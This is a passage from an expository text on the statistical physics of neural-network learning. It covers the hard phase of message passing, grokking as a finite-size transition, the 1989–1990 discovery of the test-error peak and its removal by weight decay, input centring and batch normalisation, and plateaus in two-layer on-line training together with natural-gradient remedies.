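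They therefore also analysed a fast algorithm, generalised approximate message passing. It keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for each weight and updates them all in repeated rounds, using little more than matrix multiplication. In a large system, the overlap with the teacher after one round determines the overlap after the next. The overlap stops growing at the first point where the replica free energy is flat. With two-valued weights, the algorithm therefore settles in the poor state whenever that state exists, which at zero temperature means at loads up to 1.493.

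Between 1.249 and 1.493, the examples determine the answer but the algorithm does not find it. Barbier and colleagues call this the hard phase. They knew of no efficient algorithm that does better there and were inclined to conjecture that none exists. Györgyi's calculation had already given 1.493 as the point where the poor state ends, but without any link to algorithms.

An engineer could cross this gap with 20% more data, but the gap can be much wider in other models. Zdeborová (2019), in *What Has Statistical Physics to Say About Machine Learning?*, gives thresholds for a two-layer network in which K hidden perceptrons vote on the answer. When K is large but much smaller than the number of inputs, about 7.65 examples per weight are enough to identify the hidden perceptrons, but message passing needs a number of examples per weight that grows in proportion to K.

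Standard software can do even worse. Barbier and colleagues tried a teacher with two-valued weights that answers "plus" if its weighted sum is far from zero in either direction. In principle the data determine this rule from a load of 1, the lowest value possible, and message passing learns it perfectly from a load of 1.566. An ordinary network with two hidden layers learned it only approximately, even with considerably more examples and many more training steps. But for an ordinary perceptron teacher whose weights are continuous but often zero, logistic regression, a standard statistical method, came very close to the optimum. Anyone working on that problem could conclude that it was hardly worth looking for a better algorithm.

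### Using the curves

The most obvious use of a learning curve is to decide how much data to collect. If the error is 0.5/α, where α is the number of examples per weight, a perceptron with 1,000 weights needs 50,000 examples to reach 1%. This calculation assumes that some perceptron makes no errors on the task, and an engineer with a collection of photographs has no way to know whether one exists. The engineer can instead train on part of the data, measure the error on examples set aside, and extrapolate. Researchers were fitting exponentials and other curves to such measurements in the 1990s, and developers of large models later planned training runs this way.

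The designer can choose the precision of the student's weights, but the right choice depends on the teacher's weights, which the designer doesn't know. If the teacher's weights are two-valued, a student with two-valued weights can jump to perfect generalisation at about 1.5 examples per weight, whereas one with continuous weights never becomes perfect. Otherwise, the two-valued student generally cannot represent the rule, and more data will not bring its error to zero.

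Engineers might also have improved generalisation by adjusting the amount of noise in training, which the theory calls temperature. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) reports that a student learning from noisy examples can generalise better at a non-zero temperature. Seung and colleagues found that raising the temperature sometimes also lowers the generalisation error when the student cannot represent the rule exactly. Practitioners could have learned from these results not to push the training error as low as possible. But the best temperature depends on the unknown rule, so they would still have had to find it by trying different values on held-out examples. Seung and colleagues also found that their simpler approximations generally get the shape of the learning curve wrong for rules the student cannot represent exactly, which presumably include most real tasks.

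Random inputs are a further limitation. Biehl describes them as in a sense a worst case, because they lack the clustering that Cover had noted in real patterns, and only the labels carry information about the rule. Training on real data can also produce a qualitatively different outcome. Zdeborová reports that two students trained separately on the same random teacher end up computing the same function, but two students trained to tell odd from even handwritten digits did not. In that case, a student's overlap with a single teacher no longer adequately summarises what it has learned.

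### Grokking

Schwarze and Hertz (1993), in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, calculated that the error of a two-layer network can drop abruptly with continuous weights as well as two-valued ones, once the number of examples is proportional to the number of weights. In these calculations, the drop comes from adding data. Modern networks sometimes generalise suddenly as training continues on fixed data, which is called grokking. A typical case is addition modulo a prime number, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network soon memorises the sums in its training set, but learns to do the others only long after its training error has reached zero.

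Many papers describe grokking as a phase transition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a steep curve is not enough evidence of one. A phase transition is a change that becomes sharper as a system grows, and most grokking experiments use a single size of network and task. The book also argues that the order parameter should be something other than test accuracy, since accuracy is what needs explaining.

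*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) comes closest to the calculations of the 1990s. It studies two-layer students with two kinds of teacher, a cubic polynomial and modular addition, and predicts when the student develops internal features that match the teacher's. After grokking, the network resembles the mixed state that follows a first-order transition, like ice and water side by side. The theory explains more than a curve fitted afterwards could, but it depends on a known teacher. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites it as the strongest justification for calling abrupt changes in training phase transitions. However, nobody has written down the teacher for a language model, so the theory supports the term there only by analogy.

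Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested the claim in a way that could have shown it to be false. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on addition modulo a prime. They varied the prime and the fraction of all possible sums in the training set, with 50 random starts for each combination. They treated the prime as the system size and used, as the order parameter, the extent to which the network's internal activity concentrates in its five strongest directions.

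The change from diffuse to concentrated activity became sharper as the prime grew. For each prime, Bi and colleagues also calculated a statistic called the Binder cumulant from the variation between runs with different random starts. If there is a real transition, the curves of this statistic for different primes should cross at a common point, and they crossed where the training set held about 40% of the sums. The variation between runs also kept growing with the prime, whereas it should level off if the change is gradual.

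This is better evidence than a single steep curve, though it has limits. The network stayed the same size while the task grew, so the trend may not continue indefinitely, and the data counted against only one simple formula for a gradual change. The 40% figure was measured for one network and one training recipe. Nobody derived it in advance, and it may not hold for another task. Bi and colleagues measured the networks at the end of training, so their result is evidence about how much data the network needs to find the rule, but weak evidence about why it finds the rule so long after memorising the examples.

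The runs did not show whether the transition is first-order, with a jump and a persistent poor state, or continuous. The Binder statistic for the largest primes suggested a jump, but the runs did not split into the two clear groups expected if two states coexist. The answer would matter to someone training such a network, because a run can remain stuck in a persistent poor state even when the data are sufficient. Restarting the run or adding noise might then help, but would be less useful if no such state exists.

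## One calculation, two fates: the peak in test error and the scaling of inputs

The perceptron's generalisation error falls as the number of training examples grows, either smoothly or in a jump, but in an even simpler network more examples can make the error rise. The same calculation explains both this rise and why some networks train slowly. Engineers adopted the remedy for slow training, but most didn't know about the rise in error until 2019.

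The simpler network is a linear neuron, which outputs the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N rather than only its sign. Training minimizes the total squared difference between outputs and labels. This is least-squares regression, which statisticians have used for two centuries, and it can be solved without the replica method.

### Eigenvalues of random inputs

Both results come from the N × N covariance matrix of the training inputs. The entry in row i and column j is the average of x_i x_j over the training examples. Each eigenvector is a direction in input space, and its eigenvalue λ is the average squared size of the inputs along that direction.

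Suppose that the inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. With unlimited examples, all N eigenvalues equal 1. In a limited sample, the inputs happen to vary more along some directions than along others. Let γ be the number of weights per example, which is 1/α. In the large-system limit, with γ below 1, the eigenvalues fill the range

(1 − √γ)² ≤ λ ≤ (1 + √γ)²

With 100 examples per weight, the eigenvalues range from 0.81 to 1.21, and with two examples per weight, from 0.09 to 2.9. When examples and weights are equal in number, the lower end reaches zero, so the training inputs hardly vary along some directions. With p examples for N weights, where p < N, the inputs do not vary at all along N − p directions. The eigenvalues for those directions are exactly zero, and the others move away from zero again as γ grows.

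Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, used this distribution to follow a student's error during training. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1991), in *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices*, used it to calculate training time. Their conference paper, *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, reports that the formula matches simulations with only 200 inputs.

Small eigenvalues make the learned weights sensitive to errors in the labels. If a training input has a size of only 0.1 along some direction, fitting a label error of 1 means changing the weights by 10 in that direction. The training inputs are small there only by an accident of sampling. New inputs have a typical size of 1, so the change in the weights produces errors of about 10 on them.

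A wide spread of eigenvalues slows gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which repeatedly moves the weights downhill on the training error in short steps scaled by the learning rate η. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to the solution along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. If η exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, the distance along that eigenvector grows and training fails. A learning rate small enough to prevent this makes progress slow along the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. The number of steps needed to approach the solution is roughly proportional to the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest non-zero one.

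### The peak at equal numbers

Suppose a linear teacher supplies the labels, and each label also contains random noise with variance σ². The sum of the teacher's squared weights, r², equals the variance of the teacher's output, so it measures the strength of the signal. The excess error is the student's average squared error on new inputs minus σ², the part that no student can avoid.

With fewer weights than examples, least squares has a single solution. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, noise shifts the student's weights by an amount whose average square is σ²/(pλ). Adding up all N directions gives γσ² times the average of 1/λ. For random inputs that average is 1/(1 − γ), so

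excess error = σ²γ/(1 − γ)  for γ < 1

The excess error equals σ² at γ = 0.5 and 9σ² at γ = 0.9, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

With more weights than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit every label exactly, noise included. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights ends at the shortest of them, which physicists called the pseudo-inverse solution. Its error is

excess error = r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)  for γ > 1

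The first term is the signal the student misses. The examples contain no information about N − p of the directions, so the shortest solution has no component along them. The second term comes from the noise and shrinks as γ grows, because the non-zero eigenvalues move away from zero. A student with many spare weights can fit the noise by changing each weight only a little.

For example, take a neuron with 1,000 weights and a signal five times as strong as the noise (r² = 5σ²). With 550 examples, the excess error is about 3.5σ². With 900, it is 9.5σ², nearly three times as large and worse than the 5σ² of a neuron that always outputs zero. Grosse's university lecture notes, *A Toy Model*, show the same effect with 50 inputs and between 1 and 200 examples. The test error peaks at 50 examples and then falls.

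### Removing the peak

Weight decay, a simple change to training, gets rid of the peak. It adds a penalty to the training error equal to a constant c times the sum of the squared weights. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, explained that this helps because the penalty has the same effect on the solution as adding a fixed amount to every eigenvalue, so no direction is left with an eigenvalue near zero.

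They also worked out the best penalty. If the training error is the sum of squared errors over all examples, the best c is the noise variance σ² divided by the average squared weight of the teacher. It doesn't depend on the number of examples or on the eigenvalues. In the example with 1,000 weights, the average squared weight is 0.005σ², so the best c is 200. The large-system formulas then give these excess errors, in units of σ²:

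| Training examples | No weight decay | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 550 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 900 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | no limit | 1.8 |
| 1,111 | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

With the right penalty, more data always helps. An engineer doesn't know the noise variance or the teacher's weights, but a rough guess at the penalty is enough to avoid the peak. At 1,000 examples, the best penalty gives an excess error of 1.8σ². A penalty ten times too small raises it to 3.4σ², and one ten times too large raises it to 3.0σ², but both are still far below the peak.

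Krogh and Hertz tested weight decay on NetTalk, a task in which a network learns to pronounce English words. They trained a network with a hidden layer and about 8,400 weights on between 400 and 5,000 words. Weight decay clearly lowered the squared error on 1,000 other words, and lowered the share of wrong sounds by a smaller proportion. Three strengths of weight decay, the largest twice the smallest, gave basically the same results. The theory applies to such a network only close to a solution, where the output changes almost linearly with the weights, so the experiment is stronger evidence that weight decay helps than that the theory's formula is correct.

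Engineers can adjust weight decay, and the theory gives its best setting, but they had it before the theory. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* calls it "standard" and credits Geoffrey Hinton with showing in 1987 that it improves generalisation. Other penalties were also in use. Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman (1990) penalised network complexity when they predicted sunspots and currency exchange rates in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*.

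Engineers also had practical recipes for setting weight decay, as alternatives to the theory's best setting. *A simple trick for estimating the weight decay parameter* (Rögnvaldsson, 1998) uses early stopping, which means ending training when the error on held-out examples is lowest. It estimates the parameter by dividing the length of the training error's gradient at that point by twice the length of the weight vector. The reasoning is that the gradients of the training error and the penalty must cancel at the minimum of the penalised error. An engineer can measure both lengths without knowing anything about the teacher.

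### Several discoveries of one peak

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a curve they called double descent. As the number of weights grows, the test error first falls, then rises to a peak where the model can only just fit all its training data, and then falls again. This surprised many researchers, because textbooks taught that a model with too many weights overfits and that adding more makes it worse. *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, an explainer on an internet forum, states that the phenomenon "was first discovered by" Belkin and colleagues.

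*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the peak in test error to 1989, when F. Vallet and two co-authors found it in experiments on artificial data. They trained classifiers with the pseudo-inverse solution and plotted the error against the number of examples. They also showed that regularisation, the general name for methods such as weight decay, was beneficial. In 1990 Manfred Opper and colleagues supplied the theory. They proved for particular settings that, in the large-system limit, the pseudo-inverse solution performs better on either side of α = 1 than at it.

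Krogh and Hertz cited both papers soon afterwards, so the result circulated among physicists. It also reached researchers in pattern recognition. Marina Skurichina and Robert Duin showed in 1998 that when a classifier has as many inputs as examples, adding inputs of pure random noise can improve it, because the extra inputs move it past the peak. In 2000 Duin plotted the error on real data against the number of inputs, and Loog and colleagues find those curves quite similar to the ones published in 2019.

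They also note that the peak depends on the training procedure. Opper and colleagues had found no peak for the maximum-margin perceptron, and Duin found none for the linear support vector machine, a closely related classifier. An engineer who used either method would not have seen the peak.

Belkin and colleagues went substantially beyond the older results by finding double descent in two-layer networks and in random forests, which classify by the vote of many decision trees. The linear model is an imperfect guide to these systems. Grosse points out that adding a weight to a linear neuron means adding an input, which may carry new information, while adding a hidden unit to a network adds a weight without adding information. The second descent is also limited in the linear example. With r² = 5σ², the excess error beyond the peak never drops below about 3.5σ², however many weights there are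 per example, whereas before the peak enough data brings it close to zero. Someone who took the physicists' formula literally would have concluded that it is best to have many more examples than weights.

### Inputs with a non-zero mean

The calculation so far assumed inputs with a mean of zero. Many real inputs are never negative, such as the brightness of a pixel. Le Cun and colleagues asked what happens when every input has mean m and variance v. With unlimited data, N − 1 of the eigenvalues equal v, and the remaining one is

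λ_max = Nm² + v

The large eigenvalue belongs to the direction in which all inputs rise and fall together. This eigenvalue grows with the number of inputs, and it alone requires a lower learning rate.

If images have 1,000 pixels that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, then m = 1/2 and v = 1/4. With 10,000 training images, the largest eigenvalue is about 250 and the smallest about 0.12. At a learning rate of 1/λ_max, gradient descent needs almost 10,000 steps to bring the weights a hundred times closer to the solution in every direction. Subtracting 1/2 from every pixel removes the large eigenvalue and leaves the others unchanged. The largest is then about 0.43, so gradient descent needs only 15 steps.

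Real pixels are correlated, and Le Cun and colleagues acknowledged that correlations could lead to a quite different spectrum. Centring therefore usually helps less for real data than it does for random inputs. But a large mean limits the learning rate for any dataset, because the largest eigenvalue is at least the sum of the squared means of the inputs.

The same reasoning applies inside a network, because each hidden neuron's output is an input to the next layer. At the time, many networks passed each weighted sum through the logistic function, whose values lie between 0 and 1 and so have a positive mean. Engineers had noticed that networks trained faster with the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and Le Cun and colleagues could now explain why. They also suggested giving each neuron a learning rate inversely proportional to its number of inputs, an early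 relative of later rules for scaling learning rates with a network's width. They reported that subtracting a running average of each neuron's output from that output "results in considerable reductions in learning time", and suggested doing this too.

### From the calculation to common practice

The first few years of this analysis's path into ordinary practice are well documented. In 1998 LeCun (formerly spelled Le Cun), Léon Bottou, Genevieve Orr and Klaus-Robert Müller published the tutorial *Efficient BackProp*, which recommended shifting each input so that its average is close to zero and scaling the inputs to similar variances. Scaling deals with another source of unequal eigenvalues. If one input is a length in millimetres and another a length in kilometres, their variances can differ by a factor of a trillion only because of the choice of units. Grosse calls the tutorial a classic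 and traces several standard tricks to this kind of analysis, most directly the normalisation of inputs.

The tutorial probably spread the idea further than the physics paper did. Bar-Ilan University's research catalogue lists 121 citations for *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices*, a small number given that nearly everyone who trains networks has used the idea.

Normalising hidden neurons took longer, because their averages change whenever the weights do. Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, was the first widely adopted solution. For each hidden neuron, it subtracts the average over the current batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. Grosse rejects the common criticism that the method is alchemy, a trick that happened to work, and says that Ioffe and Szegedy explained it mainly by the same analysis that justifies normalising inputs.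 He also suggests that the timing helped. Engineers had just switched to rectified linear units, whose outputs are never negative, and this brought back the non-zero means that the hyperbolic tangent had avoided.

So it is fairly certain that the idea for batch normalisation came from the eigenvalue analysis. It is less clear whether its inventors also drew on the running averages of 1991, and whether the method works for the reason they gave is a separate question. It is only plausible that later methods descend from the 1991 calculation. Many recent language models use RMSNorm, which rescales a layer's activity without subtracting its mean, so it does not apply the remedy that Le Cun and colleagues derived.

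Whitening equalises the eigenvalues completely by transforming the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variances. The natural gradient adjusts the training steps for a similar purpose. But equalising the eigenvalues can make the model less accurate even as it speeds up training. In Grosse's example, every input is a noisy copy of the quantity to predict. The signal lies along one direction with a large eigenvalue, and the other directions contain only noise. Ordinary gradient descent learns the signal first and fits the noise much later. After whitening, it learns both at the same speed, so training is faster but the model overfits severely.

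### Why engineers kept only one of the results

Centring takes little computation and requires no knowledge of the task, including its noise or the true rule. An engineer computes the average of each input, subtracts it, and sees faster training on the first run. The benefit does not rely on the large-system limit. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) states that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". Centring is a partial exception, since engineers already preferred the hyperbolic tangent but learned from the theory what else to centre.

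Engineers used the easy part of the calculation. Finding the one large eigenvalue takes a few lines of algebra, and Le Cun and colleagues pointed out that researchers working on adaptive filters had already analysed the case of unlimited data in detail. The harder result was the full range of eigenvalues at a fixed number of examples per weight. From it they predicted that training is fastest at about 5.8 examples per weight, counting the time to process every example. The best ratio in simulations was between 4 and 5, so the prediction was roughly right, but hardly anyone would throw away data that improve accuracy just to finish training sooner.

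The peak in test error also comes from the harder part, and it gave engineers less to do. Weight decay and early stopping both prevent it. Early stopping works because the directions that amplify noise have the smallest eigenvalues, so gradient descent learns them last. With 1,000 weights and 1,000 examples, the smallest eigenvalue is on the order of a millionth, and fitting the noise along that direction takes millions of steps. Anyone who stopped when the held-out error began to rise would have seen little of the peak. A warning about the peak would have mattered mainly to people who solved for the weights exactly and without a penalty, as Vallet and Duin did.

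Knowing about the second descent might have mattered more if it had encouraged engineers to try networks with far more weights than examples. One obstacle was computing time. The time for one pass through the data is proportional to the number of weights, so going from one weight per two examples to ten weights per example turns a one-day training run into nearly three weeks. This would have ruled out such networks for large datasets but not for small ones. With 500 examples, ten weights per example is 5,000 weights, which is fewer than Krogh and Hertz used for NetTalk. Haussler and colleagues mentioned handwriting networks that had more weights than training examples, which was some evidence that the approach was worth trying.

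The physicists who knew about the peak did not draw that conclusion. In their paper on weight decay, Krogh and Hertz plotted the peak, showed how to remove it, and argued that one should not expect a non-linear network with fewer examples than weights to generalise well. They added that this agreed with the "folk-lore" of the time.

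## Training dynamics of two-layer networks

Gradient descent on a linear neuron may be slow, but it always moves towards a solution. With a hidden layer, training can also stall, and the error stays the same for a long time before suddenly falling again. In the mid-1990s, physicists found a two-layer model whose training they could follow exactly from the first example to the last, and they could calculate how long it stalls.

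The physicists studied on-line learning, in which the network sees each example once and takes one step of gradient descent on it. Because each new example is independent of the current weights, they could average over it directly, without the replica method. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, describe the early work on dynamics as mainly limited to this setting, since repeated passes through the same data require much more complicated equations. This setting does not match training that reuses a small data set many times. But Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) point out in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* that it is close to current practice for large language models, which see most of their training text only once or twice.

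### Fifteen overlaps instead of 3,000 weights

Michael Biehl and Holm Schwarze introduced the approach in *Learning by on-line gradient descent* (1995). Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, then extended it to any number of hidden units. Their student and teacher are both "soft committee machines". Each hidden unit passes its weighted sum through a smooth S-shaped function g, which runs from −1 to 1, and the network adds up the results:

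output = g(J₁·x) + … + g(J_K·x)

Here x is the list of N inputs, which are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and J_i·x is the weighted sum of student unit i. The teacher has M hidden units with fixed weights B₁, …, B_M. Three sets of overlaps describe the whole system:

- Q_ik = J_i·J_k, between two student units (Q_ii is the squared length of a unit's weight vector)
- R_in = J_i·B_n, between a student unit and a teacher unit
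- T_nm = B_n·B_m, between two teacher units, which never change

With 1,000 inputs and three hidden units in each network, the student has 3,000 weights but only 6 different Q's and 9 R's.

These numbers determine the generalisation error, which here is half the average squared difference between the two outputs. The weighted sums of all the units follow a joint normal distribution, and the overlaps are its covariances. For any two units with weight vectors a and b, the average product of their outputs is

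⟨g(a·x) g(b·x)⟩ = (2/π) arcsin( a·b / √((1 + a·a)(1 + b·b)) )

Expanding the squared difference gives a sum of such products, with a plus sign for pairs of units in the same network and a minus sign for student-teacher pairs.

The overlaps also determine how training proceeds. Each example changes the student's weights by

J_i → J_i + (η/N) δ_i x,  where δ_i = g′(J_i·x) × (teacher's output − student's output)

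and η is the learning rate. One step changes an overlap by an amount of order 1/N, part of it random. Over N steps the random parts largely cancel, and in the large-system limit they vanish. Writing t for the number of examples divided by the number of inputs, Saad and Solla obtained

dR_in/dt = η⟨δ_i (B_n·x)⟩

dQ_ik/dt = η⟨δ_i (J_k·x) + δ_k (J_i·x)⟩ + η²⟨δ_i δ_k⟩

The averages on the right depend only on the overlaps, so the equations form a closed system. In a companion paper, *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla wrote out every average in closed form. A computer can solve the equations easily even for large K and M. The η² term arises because each step also moves the weights in a random direction, which makes the weight vectors longer without bringing them closer to the teacher's.

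### The plateau

Saad and Solla solved the equations for three student units and three teacher units, with teacher vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. The error drops quickly at first, stays almost constant for most of the run, and then falls exponentially towards zero.

During the plateau, every student unit overlaps equally with every teacher unit. At a small learning rate, all the student's weight vectors point along the sum of the teacher's vectors, with

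Q = 1/(2K − 1) and R = 1/√(K(2K − 1))

For K = 3 these are 0.2 and 0.26, and the error is 0.0203. A network that always outputs zero has an error of K/6, or 0.5. Three identical units therefore remove about 96% of that error, but the units must differ to remove the rest.

Gradient descent cannot separate identical units, because they receive identical updates. It can only amplify the small differences left by the random initial weights. These grow by a factor of e in each period τ/η, where

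τ = (π/2K) √(2K − 1) (2K + 1)^(3/2)

When the differences become large, each student unit aligns with one teacher unit and loses its overlap with the others. Physicists call this specialisation. Which student unit aligns with which teacher unit depends on the initial weights.

For K = 3 and η = 0.1, the differences take about 500 examples per input to grow tenfold. Two random weight vectors in N dimensions have an overlap of about 1/√N, so a network with a hundred times as many inputs stays on the plateau for only about 500 more examples per input. Saad and Solla's run started from overlaps of at most 10⁻¹², a typical value for a network with 10²⁴ inputs. With a million inputs, the initial overlaps would be about 10⁻³ and the plateau would be about 4,500 examples per input shorter.

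The formula for τ also implies that a practitioner could shorten the plateau by raising the learning rate. At least while the rate is small, doubling it halves the plateau's length. Above a rate of about 5.4/K, however, the student can no longer reach zero error, so wider networks need smaller learning rates. This prediction has a counterpart in current methods for transferring a learning rate from small models to large ones.

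If some teacher units matter more than others, the student learns them one after another, from most to least important. Singular learning theory later gave a different account of such stages.

### Simulations and missing biases

The equations are exact only for infinitely many inputs. Barber, Saad and Sollich (1996), in *Finite-size effects in on-line learning of multilayer neural networks*, calculated the leading correction for finite networks and compared it with simulations that had only 10 inputs. They studied a student with two hidden units and a teacher with one. When the initial weights differed enough to avoid a plateau, the infinite-size theory was within 10% for networks with more than 25η inputs, where η is the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, three inputs are enough. A nearly symmetric start raised the requirement to 50,000η inputs, or 5,000 at the same rate. The theory is least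 reliable when the hidden units specialise, because small random differences between training runs then determine when the units separate.

A more serious doubt is whether ordinary networks have such plateaus at all. The soft committee machine lacks biases, the adjustable constants that most networks add to each unit's weighted sum. West and Saad (1998), in *The role of biases in on-line learning of two-layer networks*, found that the plateau "all but disappears" if the student has biases and the teacher's biases differ from one another. Different biases make the teacher's units distinguishable from the start. The long plateaus therefore depend partly on the absence of biases, which made the original model easier to solve.

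### Specialisation at equilibrium

Specialisation had already appeared in calculations that ignored the path of training. In 1993, Schwarze and Hertz found an abrupt drop in the error of committee machines, which occurs because the hidden units specialise once there are enough examples. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* repeats the analysis for the soft version in the high-temperature limit. As examples are added, the student specialises continuously if it has two hidden units, but abruptly if it has three or more.

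On-line training always leaves the plateau eventually, because the plateau is unstable and new examples keep arriving. With a fixed training set, there may be too few examples to favour specialisation, and further training then does not help. *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* connects the on-line and equilibrium calculations by training networks with gradient descent on a fixed set of examples. The equilibrium theory accurately predicted the properties of the plateaus in these runs, provided the learning rate was small. A practitioner with a stalled error curve could have learned from this that either more training or more data might help, but could not have told from the curve alone which one would work.

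### Attempts to shorten the plateau

Barber and colleagues tried to break the symmetry directly by adding a penalty that pushes the student's weight vectors to have different lengths, in a fixed order. In their example the plateau vanished, and they conjectured that such methods could help greatly in practice. But West and Saad (1997) report in *On-line learning with adaptive back-propagation in two-layer networks* that the penalty fails completely if all the teacher's units are equally important, leaving the student stuck indefinitely.

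West and Saad instead changed the slope g′(J_i·x), the only factor in the update that differs from one hidden unit to the next. They replaced it with g′(βJ_i·x), where a β above 1 exaggerates small differences between units. For teacher vectors of length 1, the best value at very small learning rates is β = 4K. With three hidden units this makes the plateau almost three times shorter, and the gain increases with K. But the best β depends on the length of the teacher's vectors, and the same β slows the final approach to zero error. West and Saad left open how to set β without prior knowledge of the task.

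In *Globally Optimal Parameters for On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* (1997), Saad and Rattray asked which learning rate at each moment gives the lowest error at the end of training. They started with an arbitrary schedule and solved the equations for the overlaps forward in time. They then solved a second set of equations backward from the end to find how much a small change in each overlap would affect the final error. They used both solutions to calculate a better schedule and repeated the process. The schedule stopped changing after a few repetitions.

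For two student units and two teacher units, the best learning rate is about 1.66 on the plateau, just below the point where the weights would grow without control. It rises to 1.88 after specialisation, then drops to about 0.59 at the very end, which lowers the error immediately but would slow learning if training continued. The rise is only 13%, so a constant rate would do almost as well for most of the run.

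The learning-rate schedule matters more when labels are noisy. The rate should then stay high until the units specialise and afterwards fall gradually, eventually in proportion to 1/t. Saad and Rattray warned that recovering from lowering the rate too early may take an extremely long time.

An engineer cannot calculate this schedule for a real task, because the equations require the overlaps with the teacher. The engineer can still follow the warning about lowering the learning rate too early, because a sudden fall in held-out error is a sign that units have specialised. But if the task has several parts of unequal importance, another plateau may follow, and the engineer cannot know when the last one is over.

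Vicente and Caticha (1997), in *Functional optimization of online algorithms in multilayer neural networks*, derived the update rule that reduces the error most at each example. The rule greatly reduced the plateaus in their simulations, but it too is limited because it requires detailed information about the teacher.

### The natural gradient

Shun-ichi Amari, a Japanese mathematical engineer, had meanwhile developed the natural gradient, a training method that does not require the teacher. When two hidden units have almost identical weights, those weights can move apart by equal and opposite amounts while barely changing the network's output. The error is nearly flat in that direction, so ordinary gradient descent takes tiny steps along it. The natural gradient limits how much each step changes the network's output instead of how much it changes the weights, so it can take long steps in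 directions that barely affect the output.

Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pair of weights. For a linear neuron, this matrix is proportional to the covariance matrix of the inputs, so the natural gradient speeds up training in the same way as whitening the inputs. In the soft committee machine, the matrix depends on the student's weights and the input distribution, but not on the labels.

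*Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (Amari, 1998) suggested that plateaus might disappear or become less serious with natural gradient descent. Magnus Rattray, David Saad and Amari tested this in a letter the same year, using the equations for the overlaps, and Rattray and Saad's full analysis, *Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Multilayer Neural Networks*, confirmed it. At very small learning rates, the plateau disappears completely. With the best learning rate for each method, the time to escape the plateau grows as K² for natural gradient descent and as K^(8/3) for ordinary gradient descent, where K is the number of hidden units. Going from 10 to 1,000 hidden units therefore increases natural gradient descent's speed advantage about 20-fold.

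Rattray and Saad also found that, late in training with noisy labels, the best learning rate for the natural gradient is 1/t whatever the teacher, while the best rate for ordinary gradient descent depends on the teacher's weights. An engineer could have used the 1/t rule. During the plateau, however, the best rate still depends on the size of the network and the stage of training, and it was unclear when to start lowering it.

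The greater obstacle was the Fisher matrix, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Storing it takes about 4 terabytes at 32 bits per entry, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. Rattray and Saad assumed that the exact matrix was available. They noted that the inversion takes much less computation for two-layer networks with few hidden units and normally distributed inputs, but real inputs may be far from normal.

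### K-FAC, Shampoo and Muon

Later optimisers avoid the full Fisher matrix. In 2015 James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced K-FAC as an approximation to the natural gradient. It replaces each layer's part of the matrix with a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this means storing 2 million entries instead of a trillion.

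K-FAC's origins in Amari's work are well documented. Martens's *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) credits Amari and collaborators with pioneering the natural gradient approach. Physicists played a smaller part, showing how much the natural gradient should help in a solvable model. The method itself came from information geometry, which studies families of probability distributions as curved spaces.

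Shampoo, which Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer published in 2018, is similar to K-FAC mostly on the surface. Both keep two small matrices for each layer, but Shampoo builds them from the products of past gradients. Its inventors derived it from AdaGrad, a method with worst-case guarantees for a different kind of on-line learning.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't estimate a Fisher matrix at all. It takes a running average of a layer's gradients, arranged as a matrix, and sets all of that matrix's singular values to approximately 1, so the step is about equally large in every direction the gradient covers. Without the running average, Muon would take the same step as a version of Shampoo that used only the current gradient. Developers have trained large language models with Muon, but its success is not evidence that the plateaus described in 1995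 were slowing the training of those models.

### The equations in 2025 and 2026

Theorists now use the 1995 equations more widely than in the 1990s. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019), by Sebastian Goldt and colleagues, applied them to students with more hidden units than the teacher. Mathematicians have proved that the equations hold in the large-system limit.

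Several recent papers make the model more realistic. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024) uses inputs whose covariance has a wide range of eigenvalues, as in real data, and finds that this affects the length of the plateau. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) derives similar equations for networks that apply the same weights at every position in an input, and plots them against single training runs with 1,000 features. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) studies students that learn from another network's imperfect outputs.

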